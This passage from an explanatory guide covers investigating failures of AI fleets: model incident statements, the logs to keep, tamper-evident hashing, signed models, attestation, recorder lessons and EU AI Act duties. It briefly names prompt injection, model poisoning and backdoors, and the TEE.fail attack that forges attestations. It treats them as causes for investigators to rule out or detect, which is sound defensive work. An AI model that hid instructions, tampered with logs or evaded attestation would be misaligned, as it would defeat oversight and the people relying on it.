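> At 6:02 pm yesterday, 212 of our 900 cars in the city lost contact with our servers and stopped. Two people have minor injuries. We moved the last car off the road at 9:40 pm, and service remains suspended. We know that every car that stopped was using the same group of servers and that new settings reached those servers at 5:58 pm. We do not know whether the settings caused the failure. We have excluded a power cut and a general failure of the mobile network, because the power and network companies' records show normal service throughout and the cars that kept running used the same network. We have not yet tested whether anyone caused this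 deliberately, from outside the company or inside it. We have searched one day of login records and found nothing unusual, but we can conclude little from this because we still have to search the previous six months. The accident board is leading the investigation, and it and the police each hold a copy of our records. We will publish an update at noon on Thursday, even if we have nothing new to report.

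The third paragraph gives the evidence for ruling out each cause, so a reader who knows of a phone outage that evening can challenge it. The statement could truthfully have said "We found no evidence of a cyberattack", but most readers would have taken that to mean "there was no cyberattack", so the fourth paragraph describes how small the search was. The statement gives no percentages because on the first morning they would be guesses.

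The time of the settings change is the riskiest detail to announce, because colleagues will work out within minutes who released the settings. Leaving out a fact like this would look bad later, but the police may want it withheld if they suspect that person. In that case the operator should say that it is withholding some details at the request of the police.

When a later finding contradicts an earlier one, the operator should mark the change and leave the old version online. Microsoft took eight days to publish its full explanation of the November outage, and the account of the ground stop was still changing after nearly three weeks. People can accept that investigators have learned something new if the operator didn't claim to know more than it did in its first statement.

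## Records to keep before anything fails

An operator can tell the public which servers its stopped cars were using, and when the cars received new settings, only if it was already recording both. Most evidence in an investigation is like this, so organizations have to decide to keep it months or years before a failure.

### What to record

The table lists the main records investigators need. Each can help rule out an explanation, but only if it shows what the last column describes.

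| Record | Question it answers | Explanation it can help to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and full context | What was the system processing when it failed? | Prompt injection, if no failed unit received hidden instructions |
| Tool calls | What did an agent do, and with whose credentials? | Sabotage by the agent's user, if the agent took the harmful step without an instruction to |
| Model and configuration version of every unit | What was running, and did the failed units share it? | A flaw in the latest update, if old and new versions failed at the same rate |
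| Update approvals | Who requested, reviewed and released each change? | Tampering after approval, if the file that ran matches the one reviewers approved |
| Access logs | Who logged in, when and from where? | An attack with a stolen password, if every session traces to an authorised person |
| Clock status | How far was each clock from UTC, and was it still synchronising? | Any explanation in which the supposed cause came after its effect |
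| Training lineage (the data, code and base model behind each version) | Where did the model's behaviour come from? | Poisoning, if the behaviour traces to many unrelated and trustworthy sources |
| Power and network status | Did the units lose electricity or their connection? | A power cut or severed cable, if both were normal |

For tool calls, Ezell and colleagues recommend recording the tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent uses it. They also recommend recording how the agent got access, because an agent using its own account leaves different records from one using its user's password. In an agent's activity log, they rate only the reasoning traces, the responses and actions, and details such as timestamps as useful for all three of their groups of causes.

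Operators should also keep users' complaints, with the time of each, because a complaint may be the earliest evidence that something was wrong. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

### Logs that reveal tampering

An intruder or saboteur may edit a log to hide what happened. A hash-chained log makes such edits easier to detect because each new entry contains a hash of the entry before it. If somebody changes entry 500, its hash no longer matches the hash stored in entry 501.

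That isn't enough, because someone who controls the log can recalculate all the later hashes. The company also has to send the latest hash to an outsider, such as a regulator, every minute or so. If a forger rewrites an entry from last week, the new hashes won't match the ones the regulator holds. Only entries made since the last transmission can still be edited without detection.

Checking one entry in a long chain is slow, since the checker has to recompute everything after it. A Merkle tree, named after the American cryptographer Ralph Merkle, is much quicker. For a log with eight entries, it works like this:

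1. The company hashes each entry, which gives eight hashes.
2. It joins them in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four.
3. It repeats this until there is one hash left, the root, and sends the root to the regulator.
4. To prove later that entry 3 was in the log, it supplies the entry and three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the hash covering entries 1 and 2, and the hash covering entries 5 to 8.
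5. The regulator combines these in order and checks that the result equals the root.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. For a log of a billion entries, the proof needs about 30 hashes, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. At 32 bytes each, they take up 960 bytes. Web browsers already use logs of this kind to help expose fraudulent website certificates.

Both methods can show that nobody has changed an entry since the outsider received the hash, but not that the entry was true when the system wrote it or that the system recorded everything. A saboteur who controls the logging program can write a false entry or skip a real one. To catch omissions, the server should number its commands and each car should keep its own list of the numbers it received. If a car received command 8,112 and the server's log goes from 8,111 to 8,113, either somebody removed an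 entry or the command came from elsewhere.

A dishonest company could also keep two versions of the log and send a different root to each regulator. The regulators can detect this by comparing roots.

### Signed models and lists of components

A digital signature lets an operator check where a model file came from. The developer hashes every file in the release, including the weights and settings, then lists the hashes in one document and signs it with a private key that only the developer should have. Before loading the model, the operator's software checks the signature with the matching public key, hashes the files again, and compares the new hashes with the signed list. The check fails if even one bit of a listed file has changed.

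The signature shows that someone who held the key approved those exact files, but not that the person meant well or was the key's rightful owner. In 2020 intruders at the American software company SolarWinds inserted malicious code into an update while the company was building it. SolarWinds signed the update as usual, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. In 2024 a backdoor was found in XZ Utils, a compression program that many Linux systems use. One of the program's maintainers, who had spent about two years earning the other developers' trust, had apparently planted it and signed the releases.

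Companies can reduce these risks by requiring two people to approve each signature and by recording every signature in a tamper-evident log. For ordinary software, a second team can rebuild the program from the source code and check that the result is identical, which would probably have exposed the SolarWinds code. This is rarely practical for a large model, because training costs too much to repeat and may not produce the same weights. The developer can instead record hashes of the data, the code and the saved weights at each stage of training. Investigators could then find the first saved version with a backdoor and examine what the developer had added since the previous one.

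Dehghantanha and Homayoun also recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of a system's components. It might name the base model, the fine-tuning data and the software libraries, with a version and a hash for each. Two banks that unknowingly rely on the same base model could discover this by comparing lists. If somebody finds poisoned data in a public dataset, every company with such a list can check within minutes whether it used that dataset. But a list may be incomplete, and a listed component can still be faulty.

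### Proof of what was running

A signed file on a disk doesn't prove that the server was running that file when it failed. Hardware attestation can provide some of this proof:

1. As the server starts, a security chip receives a hash of each piece of software before it runs. The chip combines these hashes into a running total, which software can add to but not set to a value of its choice.
2. A checker sends the chip a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
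3. The chip signs the total and the random number with a key that never normally leaves it.
4. The checker verifies the signature and compares the total with the one that the approved software would produce.

If the startup process also measures the model's weights, the total covers them too. But the total reflects only what the server loaded at startup, so an intruder who exploits a flaw an hour later can change the program in memory without affecting it. The total also doesn't cover the inputs.

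People with physical access to the server may be able to defeat attestation. In October 2025 researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to intercept data moving between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys and could forge attestations for protected systems from Intel and AMD. An outside attacker would have trouble getting this access, but a data centre employee might not.

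Outside investigators need something more specific, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun call "model version attestation". This capability, which they describe as missing, would link a timestamped behaviour to the exact model, settings, retrieved documents and serving conditions that produced it. Providers could supply it by issuing a signed receipt with every answer, containing hashes of the input, output, weights and settings. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's financial advice example, the regulator could then have checked whether the model it was testing was the one that had misled clients. The provider would still need to have kept the old model.

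Each running copy of an AI agent should also have its own credentials. If an agent works under an engineer's account, the access log shows the engineer's name and investigators may accuse the wrong person. Each command should include the identity of the agent, the person it is working for and the task that led to it. When one agent hands work to another, the second should record the first agent's identifier so that investigators can trace the work back through each agent.

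An identifier shows which agent's credentials were used to send a command, but not why the agent sent it. An attacker can also steal an agent's credentials as easily as a person's.

### Recorders that outlast the failure

Flight recorder data is the best-known example of records that companies keep in case of disaster. Modern flight recorders store at least 25 hours of data. Their memory units have to withstand an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100°C, although a recorder that survives a crash may still have failed to record it.

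On 29 December 2024 a Jeju Air Boeing 737 landed without its wheels down at Muan, South Korea, and hit a concrete structure beyond the runway, killing 179 of the 181 people on board. Investigators recovered both flight recorders, but these had stopped about four minutes before the crash, most likely because they lost electrical power. The engines drive the generators that normally power the recorders, and both engines contained bird remains. American rules have required a 10-minute backup supply for the voice recorder on airliners built since 2010, but this aircraft was built in 2009.

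The missing minutes mattered because people disagreed about what the crew had done. In July 2025 investigators told the victims' families that the pilots had shut down the less damaged engine. The families and the pilots' union objected, and a full recording would have given both sides much more evidence.

Pilots can also switch a recorder off. On 19 December 1997 a SilkAir Boeing 737 dived into a river in Sumatra, killing all 104 people on board. The voice recorder had stopped several minutes before the dive, and the data recorder shortly before it. American investigators thought somebody had probably disconnected the voice recorder deliberately, and that an intentional act by a pilot best explained the crash. The Indonesian investigators said they couldn't determine the cause. The two groups might have agreed if the pilots had been unable to switch off the recorders.

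A recorder may also work perfectly and then erase the evidence. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, the plane landed, but nobody cut power to the voice recorder in time. It kept only the latest two hours of sound, so it recorded over the accident. Congress passed a law that year requiring 25-hour voice recorders.

Power companies have concentrated on clocks. Many recorders had the wrong time during the 2003 blackout, and the joint task force afterwards recommended synchronised recorders. North American standards now require the clocks on equipment that records grid disturbances to stay within two milliseconds of UTC. Phasor measurement units typically take 30 or 60 readings a second and use GPS to time each one to about a millionth of a second. They also record whether the clock was synchronised for each reading, so investigators know which times to trust.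 Because many companies own the recorders, no single company could easily falsify the whole record.

These cases suggest how to protect the logs of an AI fleet. A car that sends its logs only to the operator's cloud will lose them when the link fails, which is when investigators most need them. The car should store them onboard until the link returns, with a battery to keep the recorder running if the main computer loses power. Servers often hold log entries in memory and write them to disk in batches. If a server writes every 30 seconds, a crash can erase the last 30 seconds of entries, much as the Jeju Air recorders lost the last four minutes. Servers should send important entries straight to a second machine, preferably in another company's cloud.

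The people and agents that appear in a log should not be able to change it. Cloud companies sell storage that prevents anyone, even an administrator, from deleting a file before a set date. The operator can give control of that storage to staff who don't work on the fleet, and can let agents add entries but never edit them. It should also practise recovering the logs, because otherwise it may not discover that a recorder has stopped working until a failure months later.

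### What storage costs

Suppose an AI service handles 100 million requests a day, and the record of each one, with its full context, takes up 10 kilobytes. The records would fill 1 terabyte a day, or about 180 terabytes over six months. At $20 per terabyte a month, storing all six months of records would cost about $3,600 a month, which is very little for a service of that size. A Merkle tree over these records would add less than 1% to the total.

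Agents can be much more expensive to record. A single request from an agent may include 100,000 tokens of earlier work, or roughly 400 kilobytes of text. At 100 million such requests a day, six months of records would take up 7,200 terabytes and cost $144,000 a month to store. But most of that text repeats the agent's previous request, so the company can store each passage once and refer to it by its hash. If 95% of the text is repeated, the cost falls to about $7,200 a month.

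Keeping all the sensor data from a fleet of cars would be much harder. If each of 1,000 cars produces 1 terabyte an hour for 10 hours a day, the fleet produces 10,000 terabytes a day. Cars can instead record in a loop and save the last 10 minutes whenever they stop unexpectedly. If the whole fleet stopped at once, the saved data would total about 170 terabytes. Each car should keep its copy until a person confirms that another exists, because investigators nearly lost evidence when a Tesla marked its own copy for deletion.

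The smallest records are often the most worth keeping for a long time. If staff and programs generate 50,000 access records a day at 1 kilobyte each, a year of them fills about 18 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The main version of Stuxnet spread for a year before anyone outside Iran found it, so six months of access logs could miss the start of an attack. It would be reasonable to keep access logs, release approvals and version histories for several years, and full conversations for only a few months.

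Old models are cheap to keep too. A trillion-parameter model's weights, at two bytes each, take up 2 terabytes, which would cost $40 a month to store at the same rate.

### The EU's rules

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, will require some of these records for "high-risk" systems, which include many that screen job applicants, assess credit or run critical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, such systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lives. The logged events must help people identify risks and monitor how the system is working.

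The article sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. It doesn't mention synchronised clocks, model versions, tool calls or protection against tampering, so a provider might comply and still leave investigators without the records they most need. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs also miss failures in how people and AI work together. For example, a log may show that a remote worker approved a car's request to cross a junction, but not what the worker could see or how many other requests were waiting.

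Article 19 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Providers are the companies that develop a system, or have it developed, and sell it under their own name. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other laws, especially those on personal data, can override both minimums. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider first, then the authorities.

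The provider's own duty to report comes from the European Commission's *Article 73*. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and normally no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone died and two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first. Unlike NIS2, the article doesn't require the company to say whether it suspects malice.

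A stoppage like Wuhan's might not count as a serious incident. As Sidhu and colleagues note, the Act's definition mainly covers harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses. Police reported no injuries in Wuhan, and a traffic jam of a few hours would hardly count as irreversible.

After reporting, the provider has to investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects evidence without preventing repairs, because the provider doesn't have to wait for the authorities' permission. The rule refers to investigations, so it's less clear whether it covers a rollback meant only to restore service. A careful company would copy the evidence and notify the authorities before starting a rollback or an investigation that alters the system.

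Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules on logging and retention, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The rules now take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

The postponement delayed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, but not the reporting duty, which started on 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. The Act also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when those rules take effect, unless their designs later change significantly. On a literal reading, the reporting duty is in force but currently applies to few systems, if any.

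The Act leaves driverless cars mostly to the EU's vehicle laws. The EU plans to add similar requirements to those laws eventually.

The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises certain AI systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office can order an operator to keep any data and documents the office considers necessary to assess compliance. Such an order could stop routine deletion after a failure, but it can't recover anything the operator never recorded.

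The official guidance on incident reports is also late. The Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) followed on 26 September. Sidhu and colleagues report that the template covers what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the definitive root cause to the final report. It has fields for the incident's start and end dates but doesn't define them. Investigators who need a timeline accurate to the second would have to request the logs.

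### Privacy and trade secrets

People tell AI assistants about their illnesses, marriages and business plans, and a complete log contains all of it. A thief could steal the log, an employee could browse it, and a court could demand it for an unrelated purpose. In May 2025, an American judge in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted until late September, and most of the people affected had nothing to do with the case.

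Removing names gives only limited protection. In 2006 the American internet company AOL published search records with numbers in place of users' names, and within days reporters had identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can still recover sensitive information from logs processed this way. They add that collecting less data makes it harder to trace an incident, so better technology doesn't remove the conflict between protecting privacy and tracing incidents.

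Companies have usually kept conversations for much less than six months. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. They favour a similar approach, with a fixed initial period that the company extends if needed for an investigation. They suggest longer periods for riskier work, such as agents that help with financial decisions or make purchases.

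Keeping records for a short period works for a sudden mass failure, which everyone notices the same day, but not for something like the fraudulent investment advice, which went on for weeks before anyone understood what was happening. Six months is a defensible compromise for high-risk systems but would be excessive for a chatbot that suggests recipes.

Companies can also make stored conversations harder to misuse. They can encrypt the log and divide the key between the operator and an outside trustee, so neither can read the log alone. They can delete the text of an entry after six months and keep its hash, which leaves the rest of the Merkle tree intact. If the text is short, someone might guess it by hashing likely sentences, so the company should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and delete the number along with the text. A company can also prove to a regulator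 that one relevant entry is in the log without revealing the millions of others.

Some business customers have agreements under which the AI provider stores nothing. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, and suggest limiting who can have such an agreement. Alternatively, the customer could keep the text while the provider keeps only hashes of it. The customer could later produce the text and prove it was genuine, but could also delete anything embarrassing.

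Trade secrets are a weaker reason for not keeping records, because a company can preserve its weights and code without publishing them. Ezell and colleagues recommend letting investigators examine sensitive material on the developer's premises. A developer could also give the regulator a hash of the weights at each release. The regulator couldn't learn anything useful about how the model works from the hash, but could use it to detect whether the developer had substituted a different model after a failure.
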